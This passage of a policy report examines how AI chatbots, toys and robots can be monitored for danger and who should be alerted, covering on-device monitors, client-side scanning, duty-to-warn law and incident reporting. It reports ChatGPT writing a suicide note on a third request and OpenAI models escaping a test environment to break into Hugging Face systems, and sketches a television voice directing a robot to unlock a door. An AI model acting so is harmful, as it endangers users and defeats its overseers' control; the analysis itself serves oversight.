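|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions stopped | 71.4% | 95.5% |
| Harmless tasks interrupted | 14.3% | 7.6% |
| Median delay per action | 4.7 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
| Memory used on the phone | 3.67 GiB | Not applicable |

The phone was slightly faster because no data had to travel over the network, but it let through far more harm. The paper's headline figure of 76.2 percent comes from a version with further training, which the researchers did not time on a phone. A smaller model needed only 1.1 GiB of memory, but it stopped fewer than 60 percent of harmful actions even before compression.

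A small model can't take in a long history, so MobileGrail keeps a running note of what the user has authorised and what the agent has done. In a separate experiment without the note, it stopped 72.8 percent of harmful actions instead of 82.8 percent, and interrupted 35.7 percent of harmless tasks instead of 20.5 percent. A therapy chatbot's monitor could use the same method to track a slow change without storing a transcript, for instance by noting that the user has stopped mentioning friends. But a test on payments and bookings doesn't show how well a small model would notice despair.

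### Inside a doll and a bedroom robot

A doll could use a monitor like this:

1. Software on the doll turns the child's speech into text.
2. The monitor checks the text for danger, such as a mention of matches.
3. A language model writes a reply.
4. The monitor checks the reply before the speaker plays it. If the reply is dangerous, the doll plays a prepared sentence instead.
5. The doll adds one to a local count for that category.

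Two checks at the speed of Nakka and colleagues' filter would add about a quarter of a second, though a doll's cheaper chip would probably be slower than a phone's. To save power, a tiny model could listen all the time and start a larger one only when something seemed wrong. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (Talukder and Haque, 2026) tested this arrangement for an assistant that offers hints during conversations. The arrangement cut computation by a factor of 4.4 when the larger model had 8 billion parameters, but only by 1.4 when it had 1 billion. In a doll, a danger that the tiny model missed would never reach the larger one.

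If the language model in step 3 runs on the toymaker's server, the toymaker still receives the child's words. The monitor then protects the child from bad answers but not from observation. It protects against both only if the language model also runs on the doll.

Unlike a doll that depends on a server, such a doll could keep talking without a connection, and its monitor could keep warning and blocking. Reports would have to wait until the doll reconnected, so a parent might get Tuesday's alert on Saturday.

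The toymaker would update the monitor by sending a digitally signed file, and the doll would check the signature before installing it. This would stop strangers from changing the monitor, but the toymaker still could. A doll that spends a year in a holiday home without wifi would keep its old rules, including any faults the toymaker had since corrected. The toymaker could make the doll stop talking when its monitor is out of date, but families without reliable internet would then lose the use of the toy.

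A monitor on a bedroom robot could compare each planned action with what the residents have asked for, as MobileGrail does in apps. If a voice on the television said to unlock the front door, the monitor should block the action because no resident had requested it. A five-second delay is acceptable before unlocking a door but too long when an arm is moving towards someone asleep, so the robot would need simple limits on speed and force for such movements.

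The robot would also hear people who never agreed to be monitored. *Listening Alone, Understanding Together* (Srivastava, Basu and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone assistant that recognises its owner's voice and is meant to record nobody else. In tests on YouTube recordings, it missed about 12 percent of the owner's speech and wrongly accepted 0.8 percent of other people's. At that rate, if a partner talked for two hours, the assistant would record about a minute of it. Whispers and background noise in a bedroom could make it less accurate. The filter also reduces safety, because a monitor that ignores the partner's voice cannot detect the partner's threats.

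### Apple's abandoned scanner

In August 2021 Apple announced software that would scan photos on a user's phone before the phone uploaded them to iCloud, Apple's online storage service. The software would compare each photo's digital fingerprint with those of known child abuse images. After about 30 matches, Apple's staff could examine the matching pictures and report the user to a US child protection organisation.

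Apple announced the child warnings at the same time as the photo scanner, and many people confused the two. MacRumors' *Apple Publishes FAQ to Address Concerns About CSAM Detection and Messages Scanning* (2021) describes a reply to critics in which the company stressed that the photo matching would affect only people who stored their photos in iCloud. Apple postponed the scanner within weeks. It abandoned the scanner in December 2022, according to Tsai (2025), *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*.

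Apple kept the warnings but dropped one part of its original plan. TidBITS's *communication safety requires a screen time password in latest systems* (2024) notes that Apple had first meant to offer parents of children under 13 a notification when their child sent or received a sexual image. Of the features for detecting such images that Apple announced that month, it dropped the two that would have automatically told someone else.

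### The case against scanners that report

Client-side scanning means checking content on a device before encryption or after decryption. The best-known critique is *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), by Hal Abelson, Ross Anderson and other security researchers. The critics' case has five premises, and supporters have a reply to each.

The critics first object to scanning end-to-end encrypted messages, because a scanner that reports what it finds adds a third party to the conversation. ARTICLE 19's *Joint statement on the dangers of the EUs proposed regulation* (2022) calls compulsory scanning "fundamentally incompatible" with such messaging. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works against child abuse images, replies that matching pictures against a list of known images preserves privacy. The reply is fairly convincing for that method, because the system reveals nothing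 about a picture that isn't on the list. But finding new images or grooming, in which an adult approaches a child for sexual abuse, requires a classifier that analyzes ordinary family photos and conversations.

The critics also object that the scanner searches people nobody suspects. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (anoni.net community, 2026), the 2021 paper describes this as bulk interception spread across every device. Supporters reply that abuse is hidden, so police often have no suspect until a search finds one. Spain's representative in the EU talks mentioned more than 1,000 abuse videos that campaigners had found on TikTok. Those videos are a good argument for searching TikTok but weak evidence for scanning private messages.

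Mistakes are another concern. If people sent a billion pictures a day, a classifier that wrongly flagged one in 100,000 would flag 10,000 innocent pictures daily. Apple's threshold of 30 matches would have prevented most such errors, since one wrongly flagged photo could not expose anyone. Human reviewers can also correct mistakes, but only by looking at the pictures.

Critics doubt that scanning would catch enough offenders to be justified. More than 400 scientists argued in an open letter that criminals could manipulate the AI to avoid detection, according to heise online's *400 scientists speak out against chat control*. They preferred education, better reporting offices and targeted searches. Supporters can answer that scanning is worthwhile even if it misses careful criminals, because many criminals are careless.

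The hardest objection to answer is that whoever controls the list can add to it. A fingerprint of a protest banner looks like any other, and users cannot check what the list contains. Apple promised to refuse government requests for additions, and planned to use only fingerprints supplied by organisations in at least two jurisdictions. But when Apple explained its withdrawal in 2023, it argued that scanning for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance.

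The case against classifiers that report is therefore much stronger than the case against matching with a high threshold. Monitors for AI conversations are nearly always classifiers, because there is no list of known suicidal messages to match against. A monitor that reported users of a therapy app would therefore have the more serious problems of classifiers, including false alarms about people in distress.

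### The EU proposal in December 2026

The European Commission proposed a law against online child abuse in May 2022. According to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026), the draft provided for client-side scanning of encrypted messages, but the European Parliament rejected this, and the member states also rejected it after years of negotiation.

Temporary rules let companies voluntarily scan unencrypted messages until 3 April 2028, and Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social network Yubo do so. The rules expressly exclude end-to-end encrypted messages. Negotiators are working on a permanent law, and by late November they had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted messages from that too.

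They still disagreed about what companies could search for and under what conditions. At least nine governments wanted companies to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming. Parliament wanted to limit searches to known images and particular users, and to require a judge's approval.

The exclusion for encrypted messages then came into doubt. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports that in a document leaked on 1 December, Ireland, which chairs the governments' side, proposes to remove the explicit protection. The German Bar Association warns that companies could then choose to scan messages on people's devices before encrypting them. The phone's owner would have no say in that choice.

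Both sides have stepped up their campaigns. Nearly 600 scientists signed a letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to Breyer (2026) in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*. The IWF told the Irish government that children's safety was at risk unless negotiators agreed without delay, according to O'Keeffe (2026) in *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*. The final talks are due on 8 December, but it is far from certain that they will produce a law.

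### Who controls the device

Even a monitor that never reports can harm a user if someone else controls the device. An abusive man who knows his partner's passcode could read a local record that she had asked a chatbot about shelters. A warning on a shared screen could also expose her, and if he set up the device, he might be able to switch the monitor off. A parent could use a record of "sexual content" to learn that a teenager had asked about being gay. A monitor that shows a warning once, privately, and keeps no record may be safer for such users. But the abused partner may later want a record as evidence, so she should be able to choose whether the monitor keeps one.

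The maker also has control over the monitor. Apple's feature began in 2021 with images in its Messages app. Later updates added video and other apps, then the parent's passcode for under-13s, and then gore, violence and reports to Apple. All these changes have protective purposes, but they reached devices families already owned. A toymaker could use the same kind of update to make a monitor report what it had previously only blocked. The toymaker could reduce this risk by building the doll so that the monitor cannot access the network, but it would then need another way to collect evidence that the monitor works.

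### Downloaded models with no monitor

Someone who runs a downloaded language model on a laptop has no provider, so nobody else receives the conversation. This gives the user more privacy than any therapy company can, but it also means there may be nobody checking the model. When Nakka and colleagues put harmful requests directly to seven small models, three of the models answered more than 80 percent of them.

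A stranger can also tamper with a model and republish it. Most people need a compressed model to run it on a phone, and Nakka and colleagues describe earlier research in which a model behaved well at full size but harmfully after compression. Their filter works with any model and removed at least 87 percent of unsafe answers on average. An app developer could include it by default, but a user who controls the software can remove it.

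That may be acceptable for an adult who wants to be left alone. It is more worrying for someone having a psychotic episode, who may have chosen a local model because other chatbots kept suggesting a doctor. Nobody can force a monitor onto that person's laptop without taking control of it. Outsiders can still download the same model and test it with invented conversations, as long as they test the compressed copies that people use.

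### Evidence that the monitor works

An outsider can buy the doll and test it without involving a child. If the toymaker provides a way to feed scripted replies to the monitor, a tester could try 300 dangerous ones. If the monitor blocked them all, its true failure rate for replies like those would probably be below 1 percent. The tester could also watch the doll's network traffic. Encryption would hide the contents, but a burst of data after every blocked reply would suggest the doll was reporting. A dishonest toymaker could hide reports in routine traffic, so someone should examine the software too.

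After a few updates, the doll in a child's room may run different software from the one in the shop. If the toymaker has paid for a chip that can produce an attestation, the attestation could show which version a particular doll is running, but not whether the microphone works or whether the monitor understands a three-year-old with a cold.

A monitor that has found nothing looks the same from outside as one that has broken. To check that its monitor still works, the doll could run 20 stored test sentences through it each night and send the toymaker only the number caught. That number would contain nothing about the child, and a sudden drop across thousands of dolls would reveal a bad update. The toymaker could tune the monitor to pass these sentences, so an outside tester should write them and change them regularly. Each doll could also count the replies its monitor blocks and randomise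 the count before sending it. The toymaker could then estimate how often monitors block replies in real homes, but only for fairly common problems.

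## Who is told when a monitor detects danger

Deciding whom to tell about a danger is a separate problem from detecting it. A monitor may correctly detect that a woman is suicidal, but its alert could make things worse if it goes to a husband who beats her. Escalation means passing an alert or content to a person who can act, such as a therapist, parent, reviewer or police officer. Therapists had to decide whom to tell long before AI companies did, and courts and researchers have studied the results.

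### When therapists break confidence

Therapists generally keep their clients' secrets, because people who fear exposure may withhold information or avoid therapy. The usual exceptions are the client's permission, a court order, suspected child abuse, and serious danger to the client or someone else.

The best-known rulings on danger to others come from California. In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he intended to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The campus police detained Poddar at the psychologist's request, but released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and Poddar killed her in October.

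In 1974 California's Supreme Court held that therapists must warn a person their patient threatens. It reheard the case and in 1976 replaced this rule with a duty to use reasonable care to protect the person, which might mean warning them, calling the police or taking some other step. The court wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." Some US states now require therapists to act on such threats, while others only permit it.

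Child abuse laws leave less to the professional's judgement. Every US state requires certain professionals, including doctors, teachers and therapists, to report suspected abuse to the authorities. These professionals must report their suspicion even if they have no proof or expect the report to do no good.

### Whether duties to warn save lives

The best-known estimate is that mandatory duties to warn increased homicides by 5 percent. The economist Griffin Edwards reached it in *Doing Their Duty* (2014) by comparing homicide rates in US states that had adopted different rules at different times. Potentially violent people might avoid therapy or stop confiding in their therapists, and therapists who fear lawsuits might turn them away. But states that adopted mandatory duties may also have differed in other ways, and 5 percent of all homicides is a surprisingly large effect for a rule that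 mainly concerns people in therapy or considering it.

The evidence that reporting deters disclosure is more direct. Berlin, Malin and Dean (1991) studied a clinic for sexual disorders at Johns Hopkins University before and after Maryland required psychiatrists to report child sexual abuse that patients disclosed. Patients' admissions of abuse committed during treatment fell from about 21 a year to none, and the law did not increase the number of abused children the clinic identified. The study covered only one clinic, and its patients had unusually strong reasons to fear a report. In the trial with Californian students described earlier, where the stakes were lower, a conditional promise of confidentiality also deterred some of them.

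Lives saved by warnings are harder to measure. When a client doesn't carry out a threat, researchers can't tell from the records whether a warning stopped the client or the client never meant to act. The lack of good evidence that warnings work therefore doesn't show that they fail.

### What a provider lacks that a therapist has

A therapist who hears a client make a threat may have known him for months. She can ask whether he owns a gun, consult a colleague and see him again the next day. If she acts recklessly, a licensing body can end her career. But a reviewer at an AI provider reads a stranger's words, may not know that person's real name, and holds no professional licence that could be revoked.

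The number of cases also differs greatly. OpenAI estimates that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT users have conversations in a given week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 900 million users, that is about 1.35 million people a week, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). If reviewers spent only ten minutes on each person, the work would take 225,000 hours a week and require about 5,600 full-time staff. Monitoring for rare dangers also produces mostly false alarms.

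A chatbot does have advantages. It is available at three in the morning and can ask follow-up questions as a therapist would. A provider could use the answers to decide which cases need a person, instead of relying on a classifier's score for one message.

### Whom OpenAI tells

OpenAI's reviewers may refer threats to others to the police. CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reports that, under rules OpenAI described in 2025, the company does not automatically refer users who express suicidal intent to the police, out of respect for their privacy. ChatGPT instead directs them to a crisis line.

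Teenagers and parents can link their accounts, and OpenAI may then alert the parents to signs of acute distress. In September 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company would try to reach the parents of a suicidal user under 18 and, if it could not, would contact the authorities in cases of imminent harm.

Adults have had a similar option since May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how it works:

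1. The user names another adult, who must accept the role within a week.
2. If software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also suggests ways for the user to start the conversation.
3. A small team of trained reviewers examines the situation, usually aiming to finish within an hour.
4. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a short message explaining that self-harm came up and encouraging them to check in. The message includes no details of the chat.

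The contact never sees the conversation, but OpenAI's reviewers may read it. Their access is easier to justify than most human review because the user chose the feature, the purpose is to help that user, and the warning gives the user a chance to speak to the contact first.

OpenAI gave NPR no figures on how many people use the feature. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, called the feature a small step in the right direction. She pointed out that a user can open another account, and that a friend who declines the invitation could add to the user's distress. She would prefer a trained person to join the conversation.

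### The account OpenAI banned before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five children and a teacher at a secondary school before taking her own life, according to the German broadcaster DW.

OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. The company's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to Canada's AI minister that software had flagged the account and sent it to human reviewers, who did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI then required for a police referral. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees had reviewed the account and that some wanted to call the police, according to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. Edelson is a law firm that has sued OpenAI, but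 CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that the company has confirmed that staff considered a referral.

The monitor detected something and people looked at it, so the dispute is about what they did next. By the time of the letter, OpenAI had loosened its referral criteria to allow for users who pose an imminent risk but never discuss a target, a method or a time. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account if it discovered it today, though that judgement is easy to make after a massacre. To assess the new criteria, an outsider would need to know how many other accounts meet them and how many of those users were dangerous.

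The ban also failed to keep her off ChatGPT. After the police released her name, OpenAI found that she had used a second account and shared it with them. The company promised to get better at detecting returning users and to set up direct contacts with Canadian police. Altman apologised for not alerting the police, and British Columbia's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

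In September the province sued OpenAI in California. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the company had refused to share the shooter's chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). Without the chats, outsiders cannot judge whether the reviewers decided reasonably given the information they had.

### What Canada has proposed

By December 2026, Canada had not passed a law requiring such referrals. Its government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June. The bill's definition, quoted in *Canada's Bill C-34* (Sookman, 2026), covers chatbots that can simulate a lasting relationship, including friendship, intimacy or "therapeutic support". The government would decide later which services to regulate.

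Section 51 of Bill C-34, which Freezenet's *An Analysis of Bill C-34* reproduces, would require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation immediately if a user expressed suicidal thoughts or an intention to seriously hurt someone. The chatbot would also have to direct the user to a suitable crisis service where a person is available at that moment, so a phone number that might not be staffed would not be enough. The user could still decline the help.

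Canada's Bill C-34 would not require a provider to call the police. A new regulator would issue guidelines on when to notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the national police force, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*. British Columbia had asked for a requirement, and its attorney general, Niki Sharma, criticised the bill for lacking one, according to Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

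Hannaford (2026), writing for the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian advocacy group, objects that a system can find dangerous conversations only by examining all of them. He argues that people who know this will avoid sensitive subjects. He is right that the system must examine every conversation, but as with on-device monitors, his objection applies more strongly to reports to the police than to a check that only interrupts the chat.

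The bill was still in committee on 5 December, and members were due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Even if it passes quickly, some provisions may take years to come into force, according to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026).

### The existing duty to report abuse images

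Providers already have a firm duty to report one kind of content, apparent child sexual abuse material. In the US, they report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which makes the reports available to police. US law does not require providers to search for such material. Canada has its own reporting law for internet services.

This duty is easier to defend than a duty to warn because possessing such an image is generally a crime, so a reviewer doesn't have to predict what anyone will do.

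The reporting duty in the law on abuse images doesn't cover everything that a teacher or therapist would have to report. For example, a teacher must make a report if a girl says her father hits her, but that law doesn't apply if she types the same sentence to a chatbot.

### The case for an AI duty to warn

Someone who wants to extend the Tarasoff duty to AI providers could argue as follows:

1. Providers sometimes have good reason to believe that a user will seriously hurt someone.
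2. Often nobody else knows.
3. Telling the police or the intended victim would make the violence less likely.
4. The lives saved would outweigh the harm to people reported by mistake and to those who stop confiding.

Critics can challenge the first premise by citing the false alarms and the reported disagreement among OpenAI's reviewers. A supporter can reply that the Tarasoff ruling required only reasonable care, not perfect prediction. A law could apply the duty only after a trained reviewer judged the danger serious.

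The second premise is often true, but perhaps only because users expect the chatbot to keep what they say private. If users learned that the chatbot reported threats, some would stop making them there, as patients at the Maryland clinic stopped admitting abuse. The provider would have fewer threats to report, and the chatbot would have fewer chances to talk anyone out of violence.

The campus police knew about Poddar and released him. Nobody can show that a referral in June 2025 would have prevented an attack almost eight months later, but it would have given the police a chance to investigate. Tarasoff could have taken precautions if someone had warned her, but a provider often won't be able to identify a victim whom the user calls "my ex".

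The fourth premise depends on how many people a provider reports. If the provider reported every alert from the monitor in the earlier example to the police, 105 of every 106 police visits would be mistakes. Some would frighten people who had only written a violent story, and meeting armed officers can be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis.

These objections are strong against a duty to pass on a classifier's alerts, but much weaker against a duty to report an imminent threat that a reviewer has confirmed. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, said a legal threshold would probably not "differ very much" from the one OpenAI already had, according to 620 CKRM. But a law could also give an outside body the power to check whether the company followed its own rule, which OpenAI's policy does not do.

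### Altman's proposal for AI privilege

Altman wants more legal protection for users' conversations. Legal privilege lets clients keep certain communications with their lawyers out of legal proceedings. In August 2025 he argued that people who get medical or legal help from an AI "ought to be able to have the same protections", according to Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats*. He said that law enforcement's demands for customer data numbered in the double digits a year and were increasing.

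Under its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) discloses user data in response to valid legal process, or if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. A privilege could block some of the legal demands without necessarily preventing disclosure in emergencies, and it can coexist with a duty to warn. When the US Supreme Court recognised a privilege for psychotherapy in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), it noted that the privilege would have to give way if only disclosure by the therapist could avert a serious threat of harm.

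One could reply to Altman that lawyers and therapists get this protection along with professional duties to their clients, and OpenAI has no such duties. Altman can answer that the protection is for the user, who needs it whether or not the listener has a licence. The privilege would also be hard to apply because people use one chatbot for everything. A court might have to read a log full of recipes and job applications to find the parts that resemble therapy, which would expose what the privilege was supposed to protect.

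A privilege could also help a provider hide evidence of its own failures. Families who sue over a suicide need the chats, and British Columbia wants the shooter's chats. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by giving control of the privilege to the user, or to the user's estate after death, rather than to the company. Even then, a privilege would not stop the provider's reviewers from reading conversations or determine whom they should alert.

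### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg was a 29-year-old former health policy analyst in the United States. In the autumn of 2024 she moved in with her parents, who helped her find a therapist. Her father is a psychologist who studies depression. Her parents, her therapist and her best friend did not know she was suicidal. She had told only ChatGPT, which she had instructed to act as a therapist called Harry. She died by suicide in February 2025. Months later her friend looked through her laptop and found the conversations, which run to nearly 1,800 pages, according to NPR.

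ChatGPT had advised her to seek professional help and given her the number of a crisis line. It refused twice to write a suicide note, then wrote one when she asked a third time. Three such requests are much stronger evidence of danger than the single ambiguous messages that cause many false alarms. A reviewer who saw all three requests would have had little doubt that someone should act.

Her therapist would probably have been the best person to alert, since the therapist could have asked her about suicide directly. ChatGPT had no link to her therapist, but Grow Therapy's system could have sent such an alert because its AI coach belongs to the same service as the therapist. OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact 15 months after her death, and she might not have used it, because she seems to have been ashamed of her illness and was hiding it from everyone she might have named. A service could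 ask users for a contact when they first set up a therapist character, before they have a crisis to hide.

ChatGPT could also have done more without alerting anyone. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log, said that it never explored why Rottenberg did not want to talk to her therapist. Rottenberg's mother, Laura Reiley, believes that without the chatbot her daughter would have revealed more to the people around her. Nobody can know whether she is right, but if she is, a chatbot that keeps a user's secrets and cannot act on them may be worse than no chatbot.

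### When the parent is the danger

Now consider the fifteen-year-old from the earlier example, who tells a chatbot that her father hits her. These are the likely results of alerting different people in her case and in Rottenberg's:

| Who gets the alert | Sophie Rottenberg | The fifteen-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Her family and therapist remain unaware | Her father doesn't find out, but the violence continues |
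| The user | She sees a crisis number, as she did | She learns where to get help and decides when to ask |
| A chosen contact | A friend could check on her, if she had named one | An aunt could take her in, but Trusted Contact is only for adults |
| A clinician | Her therapist could ask about suicide | A therapist could help her plan, but would have to report the abuse |
| A parent | Her parents could stay with her, though she hadn't agreed to tell them | Her father learns that she has told someone |
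| The police | Officers could reach her in an emergency, but might make her hide more | Officers could protect her, or leave her with an angry father after an inconclusive visit |

Telling a parent might have saved Rottenberg, but could put the girl in more danger. A rule that alerts about violence at home never go to a linked parent wouldn't be enough to protect her. If she writes only that she wants to die, the monitor will detect acute distress, and the alert may go to the man who is causing it. Leaving the details of the chat out of the alert protects her only partly, because he may demand to see her phone.

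Children's privacy from their parents also depends on age. A teenager, unlike a four-year-old with a talking doll, may need to discuss sex, sexuality or a parent's drinking with someone outside the family. Human therapists have a workable compromise. In California, children aged 12 or over can consent to some counselling themselves, and the therapist involves a parent unless, after talking to the child, the therapist judges that inappropriate.

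A chatbot could ask the girl whether it is safe to contact her parents, and connect her to a child helpline if she says no. If there is time, a trained reviewer could read enough of the conversation to look for signs of abuse before alerting a parent. A stranger would then be reading about her home life, but a reviewer who saw only "acute distress, high" could not know that her father should not receive the alert.

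## Incident reports from users, families and clinicians

An incident report is an account of a harm or near-harm that someone sends to a provider, a regulator or a public database. The person who writes it chooses what to disclose, whereas a monitor may send an alert whether or not the people in the room agree. For example, a mother who hears a talking doll tell her son to keep a secret can write to the toymaker, quote the doll's sentence, and leave out what her son said that week.

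This makes reports well suited to intimate settings. Nobody has to open thousands of harmless conversations to find the dangerous ones, and the reporter chooses who receives the information and knows what it is for. Reports can also uncover harms that no engineer foresaw, because a mother can describe what she heard without fitting it into a category. But the boy didn't choose to be in the letter, and a woman who reports a chatbot's advice about her marriage also reveals something about her husband.

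### Who is able to report

A report needs someone who notices the harm, connects it to the AI, can describe it, and knows where to send the description. If each of these happened in half of all cases, independently of the others, only one case in 16 would lead to a report. Some users can hardly do any of them:

| User | What stands in the way | Who could report instead |
|---|---|---|
| A toddler with a talking doll | Can't explain what the doll said or why it was frightening | A parent within earshot |
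| A patient in psychosis | Believes the delusion, and may trust the chatbot that confirms it | A clinician or relative who asks about chatbots |
| A user who has died | Can't speak | Family or friends who can open the phone or laptop |
| A user content with a harmful dependence | Sees no harm to report | A friend or partner who is still in touch |

Families and clinicians who report on a user's behalf can also miss the AI's role. The toddler's parents may notice only that he sleeps badly, and blame a film. A psychiatrist can recognise psychosis, but won't connect it to a chatbot without asking. Most of the young people in RAND's survey who turned to chatbots when upset had told nobody. If Sophie Rottenberg had deleted her conversations, her family might never have learned what ChatGPT wrote.

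Dependence is the hardest of these harms to report because there may be no incident. A man who talks to a chatbot every evening and gradually stops seeing his friends could not say when the problem began, and he might rate the app highly. Reports will therefore mostly cover sudden, visible harms to people with attentive relatives.

### Where reports go

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports on medical devices, including those that use AI. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains that manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they recurred. They normally have 30 days, or five working days if the public needs urgent protection. Hospitals and importers also have reporting duties. Clinicians and patients can report voluntarily,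 and anyone can search the resulting database, according to *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*. But these duties apply only to products that legally count as medical devices, which a general chatbot usually does not, even if someone uses it as a therapist.

The EU's AI Act imposes a broader reporting duty, but it doesn't yet have much effect. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to tell a national authority about serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health. Providers have 15 days to report, or 10 after a death and 2 in the most urgent cases, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*. The authority must then act within seven days, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 73*.

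Article 73's incident-reporting duty has applied since 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as education and employment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as toys and medical devices. Until then, the duty applies to almost nothing in practice, and the law firm Pinsent Masons lists incident reporting among the delayed obligations. The high-risk rules also exempt systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly, so a doll that went on sale in 2027 might never come under them.

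Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Gemini, already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, which gained the power to enforce this in August 2026, according to Reed Smith. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice detailing this duty have 10 days to report a death and 15 to report serious physical or mental harm, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. They must also give users and other outsiders a clear way to report incidents, and must check the news and incident databases for cases they missed, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). A complaint to such a company from a suicidal user's family could therefore reach a regulator.

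One disclosure to the AI Office concerned OpenAI's models, which in July 2026 escaped a test environment and broke into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to report this incident but may not cover similar ones in future.

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243, requires chatbot operators to report how many times they referred users to a crisis service, but not what happened in each case. It covers chatbots that can sustain a relationship with a user, and exempts smart speakers that neither do this nor tend to provoke emotion. From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, and must also describe their procedures for dealing with suicidal thoughts. The reports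 must not contain personal information, and the office will post the data online.

The referral count protects users' privacy but reveals little about their safety. The monitor in the earlier example raised 10,094 alerts, of which 95 were correct. If each alert led to a referral, its operator would report 10,094 referrals, while an operator whose monitor missed every suicidal user would report none. The law does not require companies to report how many users they have, how many referrals were needless, or how many users in danger were not referred.

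Anyone can submit a case to the public AI Incident Database, and its editors check each submission. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI Incidents Monitor that automatically gathers cases from news coverage. Both depend heavily on published stories, so they are much more likely to include a lawsuit over a death than a toddler having nightmares.

| Channel | Who must report | What | How soon | Who can read it |
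|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device reports | Manufacturers, importers and care facilities | Deaths and serious injuries, and for manufacturers dangerous malfunctions | 30 days for manufacturers, or 5 working days if urgent | Anyone |
| EU, high-risk systems | Providers | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days | Authorities |
| EU, most capable general-purpose models | Model providers | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days under the code | Authorities |
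| California, SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Number of crisis referrals, and procedures | Yearly from July 2027 | Anyone |
| Public databases | Nobody | Whatever a submitter or news story describes | No deadline | Anyone |

### What the EU's logging rules will preserve

Investigators can do more with a report if some record of the event survives. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically. Providers of these systems and organisations that use them will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, requires otherwise. These duties start on the same postponed dates in 2027 and 2028. Parents who buy a doll for their child will not have to keep logs, because the Act does not regulate private use.

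An event log doesn't have to include the conversation itself. A doll could record that version 3.1 of its software blocked an answer about fire at 14:02, without storing the child's words. This would help an investigator confirm which version was running when a mother heard something alarming. The log would not prove what the doll said, and if the monitor missed the danger, it would show an ordinary answer.

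The toymaker could solve this by having the doll keep only the last ten minutes of sound and continuously erase anything older, as a dashboard camera does. The mother could press a button to save the clip and decide later whether to send it. The clip would still be a recording of her family, so anyone who could open it could misuse it.

### How many incidents go unreported

The best evidence on under-reporting comes from medicines. A 2006 systematic review by Hazell and Shakir covered 37 studies from 12 countries. According to *Why are there deadly drugs?*, 94 percent of adverse drug reactions went unreported in the median study. The studies compared the number of official reports with the number of reactions researchers expected based on closer monitoring in hospitals and general practices.

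Doctors do not reliably report even the most severe drug reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition in which the skin peels away. Canada had 674 cases in six years, and the national monitoring programme received reports of only 4 percent. Reporting was much higher at one Australian centre, where a study found reports for about 72 percent of 81 patients with severe skin reactions.

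Nobody has a comparable figure for chatbots. Reporting is probably worse than for medicines, because a rash is easier to see than a delusion and doctors routinely ask patients which medicines they take. But a chatbot user may have a transcript, which makes the cause easier to establish once somebody suspects it.

Reports on AI medical devices are few and often incomplete. Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a group of 823 devices. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor with an app, accounted for 594 of the reports. Babic and colleagues also write that fewer than five devices produced over 98 percent of the reports, but in their own table the four largest product categories account for 82 percent. They warn that the products with the most reports are not necessarily worse than others, since their makers may report more diligently.

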